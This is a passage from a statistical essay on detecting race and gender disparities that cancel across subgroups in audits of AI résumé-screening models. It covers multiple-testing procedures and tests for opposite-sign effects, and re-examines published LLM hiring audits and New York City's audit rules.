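Disparities that nearly cancel are almost as hard to detect from the slice average as those that cancel exactly. If the nursing disparity were +23 points, the slice's disparity would be +1 point, and the auditor would need about 23,500 résumés for an 80% chance of detecting it. About 230 software résumés would give the same chance of detecting the software cell's 10-point disparity.

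### Procedures that start from the whole slice

Auditors with many cells may be tempted to test the whole slice at 5% first, and to test its cells with Holm's procedure only if that test rejects.

This procedure strongly controls the family-wise error rate. If the slice's null is true, the procedure can't flag anything without falsely rejecting that null at the first step. If the slice's null is false, only the cells' nulls can still be true, and Holm's method controls the error rate across them.

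But when disparities cancel, the procedure stops at the first step in about 95% of audits, so it flags the nursing or software cell at most about 5% of the time, at any sample size. Adding levels makes detection even less likely. In the earlier table with disparities of +6 and −4 points, an auditor who tested everybody, then each gender, then the cells would need two chance rejections before testing any cell.

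The order works well when a slice's disparities share a sign, because the average then has the most data. To also detect disparities that cancel out, the first step needs a test that can reject even when the average is zero.

### Three local tests for the same two cells

Closed testing makes room for such a test, because its error guarantee holds with any valid local test. Let *e* be the estimated disparity in a cell and SE its standard error. For the combination "no disparity in nursing and none in software", the auditor could use any of these statistics:

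- The slice mean, divided by its standard error. She rejects if its absolute value exceeds 1.96.
- The largest cell statistic, which is the larger of |*e*/SE| for the two cells. She rejects if it exceeds 2.24.
- The sum of squares, (*e*/SE)² for nursing plus (*e*/SE)² for software. She rejects if it exceeds 5.99, the 5% point of a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom.

The table gives each test's chance of rejecting in the example, using normal approximations and the expected number of résumés in each cell:

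| Local test | 150 résumés | 300 résumés | Null it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice mean | 5% | 5% | Average null, and so also the cell-wise null |
| Largest cell statistic | 81% | 98% | Cell-wise null only |
| Sum of squares | 86% | 99% | Cell-wise null only |

The average null is true here, so an auditor who used either cell-based test and reported a disparity "for Black women on average" would be wrong in more than 80% of audits (last column).

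Closed testing lets her use both kinds of test where they are valid. In the family of nursing, software and both jobs together, if any two nulls are true, the third is too, so every combination of two or three nulls is the cell-wise null. She can test that null with a cell-based statistic and use the slice mean only for the slice's own null. With the sum of squares, this procedure flags nursing 76% of the time and software 45% with 150 résumés, and 97% and 75% with 300. It still flags the slice at most about 5% of the time.

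In a larger family, the auditor has to work out what each combination of nulls implies about the cells before choosing its local test. In the +6 and −4 pattern, the average nulls for both genders and both job types are all true, although every cell has a disparity. A cell-based test would wrongly reject this combination, so the local test has to use the four slice averages. If the combination also includes the null for one cell, it implies that all four cells have zero disparity, so a cell-based test becomes valid.

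The better cell-based statistic depends on how many cells have disparities. Suppose a slice has 100 cells of independent data:

| Pattern | Largest cell statistic | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| One cell 5 standard errors from zero, the rest at zero | 94% | 50% |
| Every cell 1 standard error from zero, with mixed signs | 49% | over 99% |

The sum of squares includes the noise from all 100 cells, which can hide one large disparity. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* discusses essentially the same test for finding an effect in at least one of several medical studies, and warns that it has poor power. In the second pattern, though, the sum is the only one of the two tests that reliably rejects. That rejection shows that there are disparities in the slice, but the auditor can seldom tell which cells they are in.

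### Disparities that differ and disparities with opposite signs

An auditor may want to show cancellation, meaning that the model favours a group in some cells and disfavours it in others. Trial statisticians call this a *qualitative* or *crossover* interaction. In a *quantitative* interaction, effects differ in size but not direction, as when disparities are −6 points in software and −1 in nursing.

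The usual test for differences between cells can't distinguish disparities that differ only in size from disparities with opposite signs, because its null hypothesis is that all cells have the same disparity. Rejecting it would be correct for disparities of −6 and −1 as well as for +20 and −10.

Gail and Simon introduced the standard test for opposite signs in 1985. Its null is that every disparity is zero or positive, or that every disparity is zero or negative. The calculation has three steps:

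1. Add up (*e*/SE)² over the cells with positive estimates to get Q₊.
2. Do the same for the cells with negative estimates to get Q₋.
3. Take the smaller of the two as the test statistic, Q.

A large Q requires strong evidence in both directions. The documentation for the statistics package SAS, SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, computes the p-value from chi-square probabilities with binomial weights. For *k* cells,

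p = Σ P(*B* = *h*) × P(χ²_*h* > Q), for *h* = 1 to *k* − 1,

where *B* is the number of heads in *k* − 1 fair coin tosses and χ²_*h* has *h* degrees of freedom.

For two cells, *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine* (Hudson and Shojaie, 2020) simplifies the p-value to half of P(χ²₁ > Q). At the 5% level, the auditor needs one cell's statistic above 1.645 and the other's below −1.645. The earlier closed-testing example had estimates of +4.6 points in nursing and −3.8 in software, with statistics of 2.66 and −2.19. Q is 2.19² ≈ 4.8 and the p-value is 1.4%, so the auditor can report that the two disparities have opposite signs.

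The two tests have quite different power in the +20/−10 example:

| Claim | Null | 150 résumés | 300 résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disparities differ | Both are equal | 92% | over 99% |
| The disparities have opposite signs | Both are ≥ 0, or both are ≤ 0 | 51% | 83% |

*Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* calls the Gail–Simon test and a later alternative "biased and not very powerful". A test is *biased* if some real effects make it reject less often than its nominal level. The bias arises because the null includes models with a huge disparity in one cell and none in the other. To keep the error rate at 5% for those models, the test has to be very strict for others. It rejects only 0.5% of the time if neither cell has a disparity, and 1.6% of the time if the true disparity is half a standard error above zero in one cell and half a standard error below zero in the other.

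The alternative is the range test. *A comparison of the power of two tests for qualitative interactions* (Piantadosi and Gail, 1993) introduced it and found it more powerful in some cases. The range test uses only the largest and smallest standardized estimates, so it should do best when few cells have disparities in the opposite direction from the rest. Hudson and Shojaie note that the two tests are essentially equivalent when there are only two cells.

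Many auditors will care more about whether *any* cell is disfavoured than about opposite signs. SAS reports one-sided versions of the test for this purpose. The null is that no cell has a negative disparity, and the statistic is Q₋ alone. For two cells the 5% limit is 4.23, which gives a 42% chance of rejecting with 150 résumés and 72% with 300. Power is lower than for the opposite-signs test because the one-sided limit has to allow for chance results in both cells. The opposite-signs test gains power from the clear positive disparity in nursing, but only when such a disparity exists.

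Testing each cell separately can't show that the model has a disparity in software but none in nursing, even if only software is significant. Hudson and Shojaie show that this conclusion can be wrong almost every time. If both cells have a disparity but one is much smaller, there are sample sizes at which the larger is almost certain to be significant and the smaller almost certain not to be. A likelihood ratio test doesn't help. It can never reject the null for this claim, because no amount of data can establish that a disparity is exactly zero. They propose testing whether the larger effect is more than some multiple of the smaller one, such as five times, which data can support.

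### The cost of testing every cell

The direct way to find hidden disparities is to test every cell with Holm's procedure. The price depends on the strictest limit a cell might face, which is 5% divided by the number of cells, *m*. For a two-sided test, the number of résumé pairs needed in a cell is about

*n* = (z₁ + z₂)² × *v* / *d*².

Here *d* is the disparity to detect and *v* is the variance of the paired differences. The value z₁ is the normal critical value for a two-sided test at 5%/*m*, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection. If the two copies get different answers in 30% of pairs, *v* is 0.30 − *d*². The totals below assume equally many pairs in every cell:

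| Cells | z₁ | Pairs per cell, 10-point disparity | Total | Pairs per cell, 5-point disparity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 228 | 228 | 934 | 934 |
| 10 | 2.81 | 387 | 3,870 | 1,585 | 15,850 |
| 100 | 3.48 | 542 | 54,200 | 2,224 | 222,400 |
| 2,592 | 4.27 | 759 | 1.97 million | 3,113 | 8.07 million |

The last row uses the number of cells in the European example by Himmelreich and colleagues, which is 2,592. The number of cells adds more to the total pairs required than the multiple-testing correction does. Going from one cell to 2,592 multiplies the pairs needed per cell by only 3.3, but every cell has to be filled. Without the correction, the auditor would still need about 590,000 pairs to detect 10-point disparities.

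Testing every cell would also produce many false flags. Himmelreich and colleagues state their decision rules "ignoring multiple testing". Under their optimist's rule, a 5% test of each of the 2,592 cells would wrongly flag about 130 if the model's performance in every cell were exactly at the acceptable minimum.

An auditor who can generate résumés and query a model automatically may be able to collect two million pairs, but an audit of historical records is limited to the cases that exist. The COMPAS data used by Cherian and Candès cover 6,781 defendants, an average of fewer than three for each of 2,592 cells. If the auditor draws cases in proportion to the population instead of filling the cells equally, the rarest cell determines the required sample size. If one applicant in 10,000 belongs to that cell, the sample would have to include about 7.6 million applicants to contain 759 from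 it.

A name audit can use fewer pairs by screening the cells first. Suppose the auditor submits 250 pairs in each of the 2,592 cells and keeps the cells that are significant at an uncorrected 5%. If few cells have disparities, about 130 will pass by chance. A cell with a 10-point disparity will pass about 84% of the time. She then draws about 800 fresh pairs for each cell that passed and applies Holm to the new results alone. The overall chance of flagging a cell with a 10-point disparity is again 80%, but the total falls from 1.97 million pairs to about 750,000. The FWER guarantee holds because she doesn't test the cells on the data she used to choose them.

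Controlling only the false discovery rate, as Cherian and Candès do for flags, would also make the significance thresholds less strict if many cells have disparities. If only a handful do, the thresholds would be almost as strict as Holm's.

### Groups that are too small to test

Some groups are too small for any result to be significant. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate how small in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. Their method compares the rate of favourable decisions in a group with the rate for everyone else. It uses an ordinary large-sample test if there are at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions both inside and outside the group. Otherwise, it uses a Bayesian calculation with a flat prior and rejects parity if the 95% credible interval excludes zero.

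An example from US census income data shows why small groups need different treatment. For a group of two girls under 18, the ordinary 95% interval for the disparity ran from −20.4 to −19.2 points, which is far too narrow for two people. The bootstrap gave the same interval, because resampling two identical outcomes produces no variation. The Bayesian interval ran from −19.0 to +48.8 points.

The smallest result that counts as evidence of disadvantage depends on how common unfavourable decisions are overall:

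| Unfavourable decisions in the population | Result needed in the group |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6 of 10 |
| 40% | 8 of 10 |
| 50% | 9 of 10 |
| 90% | 35 of 35 |

In the last case, all 34 people in a group could be rejected without the test detecting a disparity. This is a serious limitation for hiring models, which reject most applicants.

These figures come from testing each group separately at 5%. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* describes the method as applying "multiplicity corrections across the subgroup family", but the published algorithm compares every group's p-value with the same uncorrected level, and the experiments include no correction either. Under the same Bayesian rule, dividing the 5% by the number of groups would raise the minimum from 35 people to 56 for 10 groups, 78 for 100 and 109 for 2,592.

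The Bayesian small-sample test can also have a false-positive rate above 5% for a single group. Suppose 30% of a very large population gets unfavourable decisions and a group of ten has the same true rate. The test rejects if the group has no unfavourable decisions or at least six, which happens 7.6% of the time. Ferrara and colleagues describe their credible intervals as calibrated for any sample size. This holds on average over the prior, but a valid p-value has to keep the false-positive rate within the limit at every true rate. Holm's procedure therefore can't guarantee FWER control if it uses these results as p-values.

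*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* extends this work to model training. Its method, SAFER, adds a penalty for disparities to the training objective, but largely exempts groups whose disparity is within about 1.96 standard errors of zero. This is meant to keep the model from losing accuracy by correcting differences that are only noise.

In a simulated benchmark, the model correctly accepts 70% of qualified people in some small groups, compared with 85% in the large reference group. A conventional penalty reduced the average gap in the smallest groups by 9.0 points on the training data but only 3.7 points on new data, so much of the apparent improvement was overfitting. SAFER reduced the gap by 9.8 points on the training data and 7.1 points on new data, with a similar loss of overall accuracy. Without a penalty, however, the 15-point gap was statistically significant in only about 9% of runs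 when a group had 5 qualified people, compared with 52% for 30 people and 95% for 120. SAFER gives little protection to a group that stays below its threshold, even if the disparity is real.

SAFER doesn't control the FWER either. Its training threshold and main fairness score treat each group separately, and only the reported number of violations uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The benchmark also contained ten groups with no gap, and at least one of them crossed the threshold in 6 of 10 runs. With ten independent 5% tests, that would happen in about 40% of runs. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* leaves FWER control of the training threshold to future work.

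It sensibly advises auditors to report groups below the threshold as unresolved, along with each group's size and the smallest disparity the audit could have detected. Auditors can then collect more data or look for other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how its operators apply it.

### Averaging the error rate over the people affected

Since strict limits make small cells so expensive to test, an auditor might prefer the less strict *population-wise error rate* from the first section, which Brannath and co-authors proposed. Luschei and Brannath describe it as an average of family-wise error rates, each restricted to one subpopulation. In audit terms, it is

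Σ *w*_c × P(at least one false rejection among the slices that contain cell c),

where *w*_c is the cell's share of the whole population. A false finding counts only for the people it concerns, so this rate never exceeds the FWER.

The case for controlling the population-wise error rate is strongest when groups don't overlap. Each person in the 2,592-cell example belongs to exactly one cell, so testing every cell at 5% keeps the population-wise rate at 5% with no correction. Without the correction, detecting a 10-point disparity takes 228 pairs per cell instead of 759.

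The reduction in cases needed is smaller when slices overlap. The same six attributes produce 14,040 slices, but each person belongs to only 64 of them, because a slice that includes that person either fixes each attribute at their value or leaves it open. Testing every slice at 5%/64 keeps each person's risk, and so the average, at or below 5%. An auditor would need about 41% fewer cases per slice than when testing at 5%/14,040.

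Whether this is reasonable depends on whom an error harms. In a trial, a false finding exposes only the patients in one group to a treatment that doesn't work. A false *certificate* likewise harms the people in the certified slice, who are left with an undetected disparity. A false *flag* mainly harms the model's developer, who has to answer every flag. If the model has no disparities, testing 2,592 separate cells at 5% produces about 130 false flags, yet the population-wise rate is still 5%. The FWER is therefore the better choice for flags that could lead to penalties.

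Even for certificates, an average can hide a high risk for a small group. Suppose an auditor certifies a model on one task for 95% of its users. The other 5% are a minority who use the model for ten other tasks, each with its own certificate and its own data. If every disparity is just outside the tolerance, any of the eleven certificates would be false if issued. Testing each at 3.6% keeps the population-wise rate at 5%, but each minority member has about a 31% chance of receiving at least one false certificate, compared with 3.6% for everyone else.

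The definition by Kearns and colleagues has the same weakness, because it multiplies a group's disparity by its size. The auditor can avoid this weakness by limiting each cell's risk instead of the average risk. In this example, she could test the majority's certificate at 5% and each of the minority's ten certificates at 0.5%. The minority's certificates would need more data, but nobody's risk would exceed 5%.

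## Opposite disparities measured in language models, re-examined with correction

Researchers have run several large audits of language models that screen résumés, and some report results for race and gender together. One of these contains a clear near-cancellation, and another has a pair of opposite results that is much weaker than it looks.

### A racial gap that nearly cancels between women and men

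An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They randomized education, work experience and skills, and gave each résumé a name suggesting a Black or White man or woman. The scores differed as follows:

| Group | Score relative to White men |
|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 |
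| White women | +0.223 |
| Black men | −0.303 |

Black women therefore scored 0.156 points higher than White women, while Black men scored 0.303 points lower than White men. If half of the Black applicants are women, their average disparity is

0.5 × (+0.156) + 0.5 × (−0.303) = −0.074.

This matches the overall gap between Black and White applicants that An and colleagues report. They say only that its p-value is below 0.1, so a test at the 5% level would not have rejected the null hypothesis that the average gap is zero. The average gap would be zero if about 66% of the Black applicants were women.

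The published figures are enough for a rough test of whether the two disparities have opposite signs. A p-value between 0.05 and 0.1 implies a standard error of about 0.04 for the overall gap. If the four groups are the same size, the standard error for each gender's gap is about 0.06. The men's gap is roughly five standard errors below zero, and the women's gap is about two and a half above it. Closed testing of women, men and everybody flags both gaps, and the Gail–Simon test for opposite signs gives a p-value below 1%. This calculation treats every résumé as independent, so it overstates the evidence if the researchers reused a short list of names.

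The disparities cancel more completely for some outcomes than for others. Suppose an employer hires every applicant who scores at least 80, which is about 35% of them. Black women are then 1.7 percentage points more likely to be hired than White men, White women are 1.4 points more likely, and Black men are 1.4 points less likely. The racial gap is +0.3 points among women and −1.4 among men, which averages to −0.55.

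The same researchers later tested four more models. All five models favoured women, and most scored Black men lower than White men, according to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025).

### Holm's procedure on a table of 234 comparisons

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2026) audited 13 model versions from eight companies, using the free services that a hiring manager might try. The audit used three invented résumés: a strong one for a finance director, a reasonable one for a human-resources manager and a weak one for a senior vice president in a bank card company's fraud division. Each model rated every résumé from 1 to 100, both with names suggesting Black, Hispanic or White men or women and with the name removed.

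The paper describes 18 names, but its list contains 24 and the reported statistics also fit 24. Each race and gender group therefore has four names, each rated three times, which gives 12 ratings per résumé. Webster compared these with six ratings of the nameless résumé.

Testing thirteen models on three résumés and six groups gives 234 comparisons. Thirteen comparisons have no p-value, mostly because Grok 3 gave every finance and human-resources résumé exactly 92. Of the other 221, at least 60 have a p-value of 0.05 or less, while chance alone would produce about 11.

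Holm's first limit for 221 tests is 0.05/221, or about 0.00023. The table lists 14 p-values as "< 0.001" and the next smallest as 0.01, so at most 14 results can remain significant after correction. We can't tell from the printed values whether those 14 do, but we can approximately recalculate their p-values because the paper also gives each difference, its effect size and the standard deviation of the nameless ratings. The other printed p-values match Welch's *t*-test with 12 ratings in one group and 6 in the other.

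On this basis, the 14 p-values range from well below 0.0001 to about 0.005. The label "< 0.001" therefore seems to include any value that rounds to 0.00. These are the four smallest:

| Model and résumé | Group | Difference from nameless résumé | Recalculated p-value | Holm's limit | Survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, fraud | Hispanic women | −23.8 | < 0.0001 | 0.000226 | Yes |
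| Mistral Medium 3, human resources | White men | −6.3 | 0.000219 | 0.000227 | Barely |
| Mistral Medium 3, human resources | Hispanic men | −4.7 | about 0.0003 | 0.000228 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, fraud | Black women | −20.8 | about 0.0003 | – | No |

Whether the second result remains significant depends on which comparisons the auditor counts. If she fixed the family of tests in advance, it also includes the 13 comparisons without a p-value. Holm's second limit is then 0.05/233, or 0.000215, and only the result for Hispanic women remains significant.

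Webster used a Bonferroni correction for the 18 comparisons within each model, which gives a limit of 0.0028. About five of the 14 recalculated p-values are above that limit. The text also lists Claude's human-resources results and o4-mini's finance results as surviving correction, although their smallest p-values in the table are 0.01 and 0.02. Correcting within each model controls the error rate only for that model. Across 13 independent audits of models with no disparities, the chance of at least one false finding would be up to 49%.

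Even the surviving result provides little evidence about ethnicity or gender on its own. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the fraud résumé lower with any type of name, by 8.3 points for White women and 17 to 24 points for the other groups. All six comparisons also use the same six nameless ratings, so if those were high by chance, every group would appear penalized.

### One possible penalty and noise

Gemini 2.5 Pro produced what looks like cancellation in the same table. Compared with the nameless human-resources résumé, its ratings were 2.0 points higher for Black women (p = 0.40) and 6.4 points lower for Black men (p = 0.02). With equal shares, the average is

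0.5 × (+2.0) + 0.5 × (−6.4) = −2.2 points.

Webster reports the same pooled figure, with a p-value of 0.351. The average would be zero if women made up 76% of the Black applicants, which is plausible for a human-resources job.

But neither result is close to significant under Holm's procedure, and even without correction the evidence for opposite signs is weak. The 95% interval runs from about −3 to +7 points for Black women and from about −12 to −1 points for Black men. The Gail–Simon p-value for opposite signs is 0.20.

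The positive result for Black women also disappears when the reference is White applicants of the same gender instead of the nameless résumé. The model rated White women 1.8 points above the nameless résumé and White men 1.6 points below it, so the disparity becomes +0.2 points for Black women and −4.8 for Black men. These data are best read as one possible penalty for Black men and otherwise noise.

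There is better evidence that the model treated Black women and Black men differently. The gap between them is 8.4 points, and it doesn't depend on the nameless ratings. Its p-value is about 0.0004, close to the Bonferroni limit for the 117 such gender gaps in the table (13 models, three résumés and three racial groups). However, the p-value calculation treats three ratings of the same name as independent, and each group has only four names.

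### Whether the direction changes between jobs

Jobs and tasks can serve as capability slices, and disparities could cancel between them as well as between genders. OpenAI's o4-mini seems to provide an example in Webster's table:

| Ratings of Black-named résumés | Finance | Human resources | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with the nameless résumé | −4.3 (p = 0.003) | +3.1 (p = 0.137) | +7.9 (p = 0.005) |
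| Compared with White-named résumés | +1.2 | −0.3 | +4.2 |

In the first row, the finance and fraud results have opposite signs, and each is significant before correction. The p-value for opposite signs is 0.0025, which is above the Bonferroni limit of 0.0013 for the 39 combinations of model and race. In the second row, White-named résumés moved in the same directions, which shows that most of the reversal comes from adding any name. Each job also had only one résumé, so even a real reversal could reflect the quality of the résumé instead of the job.

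*FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on authentic résumés from ten occupations, comparing each résumé's original score with its score after edits that suggested a race or gender. GPT-4o scored Asian versions 0.29 points higher than the originals on average. Its shift for Asian versions was its largest racial shift in each of the five occupations in the main table, ranging from +0.20 in finance to +0.56 in business development. Llama 3.3 70B scored Asian versions 0.36 points lower than the originals, but it also scored White versions 0.30 points lower, so the gap between the two was only 0.06.

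GPT-4o-mini is the only model in that table with a visible change of direction for the same group across occupations. Its scores for White versions changed by +0.06 in human resources, −0.08 in information technology and +0.08 in teaching. Wen and colleagues give no standard errors for these figures, and the table lists only the largest shift in each occupation, so a reversal this small could easily be noise. They also didn't examine combinations of race and gender.

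Studies with more data per job find that the direction of disparities varies less between jobs. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women whether a job had a high or low share of female workers, and disfavoured Black men whether it had a high or low share of Black workers.

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested five models on 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format, with 12 pairs of male and female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. The advantage appeared in all four roles (finance manager, doctor, secretary and nurse) and was largest for secretaries and smallest for nurses. Unusually for this literature, the researchers used Holm's procedure for their main tests and controlled the false discovery rate for exploratory ones.

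A slice can also show parity because the model isn't comparing the candidates. In *Decision-Architecture Dependence and Patient-Gender-Conditioned Allocation in Large-Language-Model-Assisted Nursing Allocation*, three models chose between a male and a female nurse. For technical tasks and patient education, they always chose whichever candidate came first, so they chose the man 50% of the time. The choice didn't depend much on the nurse except in intimate care, where they chose the man 25% of the time.

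Grok 3 is a similar case. It had no disparities for the finance and human-resources résumés in Webster's audit, but it gave a 92 to a restaurant worker's résumé stuffed with irrelevant finance terms. An auditor could correctly certify that its disparities were within tolerance even though the model would be useless for hiring.

### Changed decisions behind a small average

Gao and colleagues counted how many decisions changed in each direction in their paired audit. GPT-3.5-turbo called back only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. Even the model with a clear gap against Black applicants favoured them in almost a third of the pairs where the decisions differed.

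GPT-5.4-mini had an average racial gap of only 0.14 percentage points, or a net difference of about 34 out of 24,024 pairs, which was not significant. But every model released in 2024 or later gave different answers in at least 547 pairs, so GPT-5.4-mini must have favoured the White-named applicant at least 256 times and the Black-named applicant at least 290 times. Gao and colleagues set the models to answer deterministically. If the answers really were repeatable, the sharp null is false for GPT-5.4-mini, although the data are compatible with the average null. The counts don't show whether the differences follow a pattern, such as favouring one group in some jobs and the other group elsewhere.

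The gender results cover 13 models and 48,048 pairs for each. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other twelve favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no significant gap. A Bonferroni correction across the models removes one of these gender findings and two of the racial ones. (The paper gives the corrected gender limit as 0.005, but 0.05/13 is 0.0038. The verdicts are the same.)

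These gender gaps are averages over Black and White applicants. The researchers generated applications for all four combinations of race and gender, so they could report four callback rates per model without collecting more data. Without those rates, readers can't tell from the study whether the near-cancellation in GPT-3.5's scores also occurs in newer models.

### Signed scores on a question-answering benchmark

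The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) tests stereotypes with multiple-choice questions about two people, such as which of them stole something. Some questions provide enough context to identify the right person. Others don't, and the correct answer is "unknown". The usual bias score is

2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers other than "unknown") − 1.

The score runs from −1, when every counted answer goes against the stereotype, to +1, when every counted answer follows it. For questions without enough context, researchers multiply the score by the model's error rate.

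Opposite biases cancel in this score. If a model gives 60 stereotyped answers out of 100 on one topic and 40 out of 100 on another, the separate scores are +0.2 and −0.2 and the combined score is zero. Multiplying by the error rate can also hide a bias, because a model that correctly answers "unknown" 98% of the time gets at most 0.02 even if all of its errors follow the stereotype.

*Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) tested six models and found disparities in opposite directions. The models were more accurate when the right answer fitted a stereotype on questions that gave enough context and combined race with income, but five of the six were more accurate when it contradicted a stereotype on questions that combined race with gender. These tendencies could offset each other in a single score for both sets of questions. The study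 also found that outcomes could remain uneven across groups even when its measures of disparity were low.

Developers often condense their results on this benchmark. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, gives one overall bias score for questions with enough context and another for questions without it. An overall score near zero could mean little bias or two biases that cancel out.

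### What New York City's audit rules require

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023, and according to Gao and colleagues, it still required bias audits in June 2026. Under the city's rules, auditors must report results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by every combination of the two. Each category's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the highest category's rate. If a tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the proportion of people in the category who score above the median.

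With GPT-3.5's scores and a cutoff of 80, An and colleagues' figures imply that about 34.7% of Black applicants and 35.3% of White applicants would be hired, an impact ratio of 0.98. Across the four combinations of race and gender, the rates range from about 33.2% for Black men to 36.3% for Black women, a ratio of 0.91. Both ratios are above 0.8, the level below which US employment regulators traditionally suspect discrimination, but only the combined comparison shows that Black men have the lowest rate.

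The rules don't require results by type of job, so disparities that cancel between jobs can stay hidden. They also don't require a significance test or a correction for multiple comparisons. The auditor may leave out categories with less than 2% of the data, which avoids some of the noisiest ratios but leaves the smallest groups unexamined. The remaining categories can still contain few people. If everyone has a 35% chance of selection, a category of 50 people has about a 12% chance of a ratio below 0.8 relative to a very large category.

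False flags could become more costly as litigation increases. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

### Names, prompts and newer models

Almost all of these hiring studies use names to stand for groups. Webster checked that every model associated the names with the intended race and gender, but that doesn't make four names representative of Black women. If a model is biased against one name, the average for a group of four shifts by a quarter of that bias, and repeating the queries won't remove it. Wilson and Caliskan found in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* that how common a name is also affects which résumés a model selects. *Bias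 in the Tails* (2026) uses a much larger set of 40 first names for each of eight race and gender groups, and treats its labels as the race and gender a name suggests, not as people's actual demographics.

Removing names reduces a disparity only when the names cause it. In the Japanese study, removing them eliminated nearly all of the advantage for women, while an instruction to ignore gender had no meaningful effect. In the Texas audit of real teaching applications, removing names and other obvious signals hardly changed the gaps.

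Results also depend on the task and the prompt. GPT-3.5 favoured women when An and colleagues asked for a score, but favoured men when Gao and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no answer. The studies also used different résumés and prompts, and possibly different versions of the model, so it isn't clear which difference caused the reversal. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) lists prompt wording and candidate order among the main measurement problems in this literature.

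Older results are a poor guide to newer models. In Gao and colleagues' audit, OpenAI's models favoured White applicants in 2023, favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no significant gap in 2026. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that efforts to correct bias after a model's initial training may explain why some models now favour women and non-White candidates. If so, each new round of training could change the size or direction of a disparity, and different cells might not change in the same way.

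None of these audits measures actual hiring, where the effect of a model's scores depends on how recruiters use them. That effect can be large. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated, racially biased model and followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.
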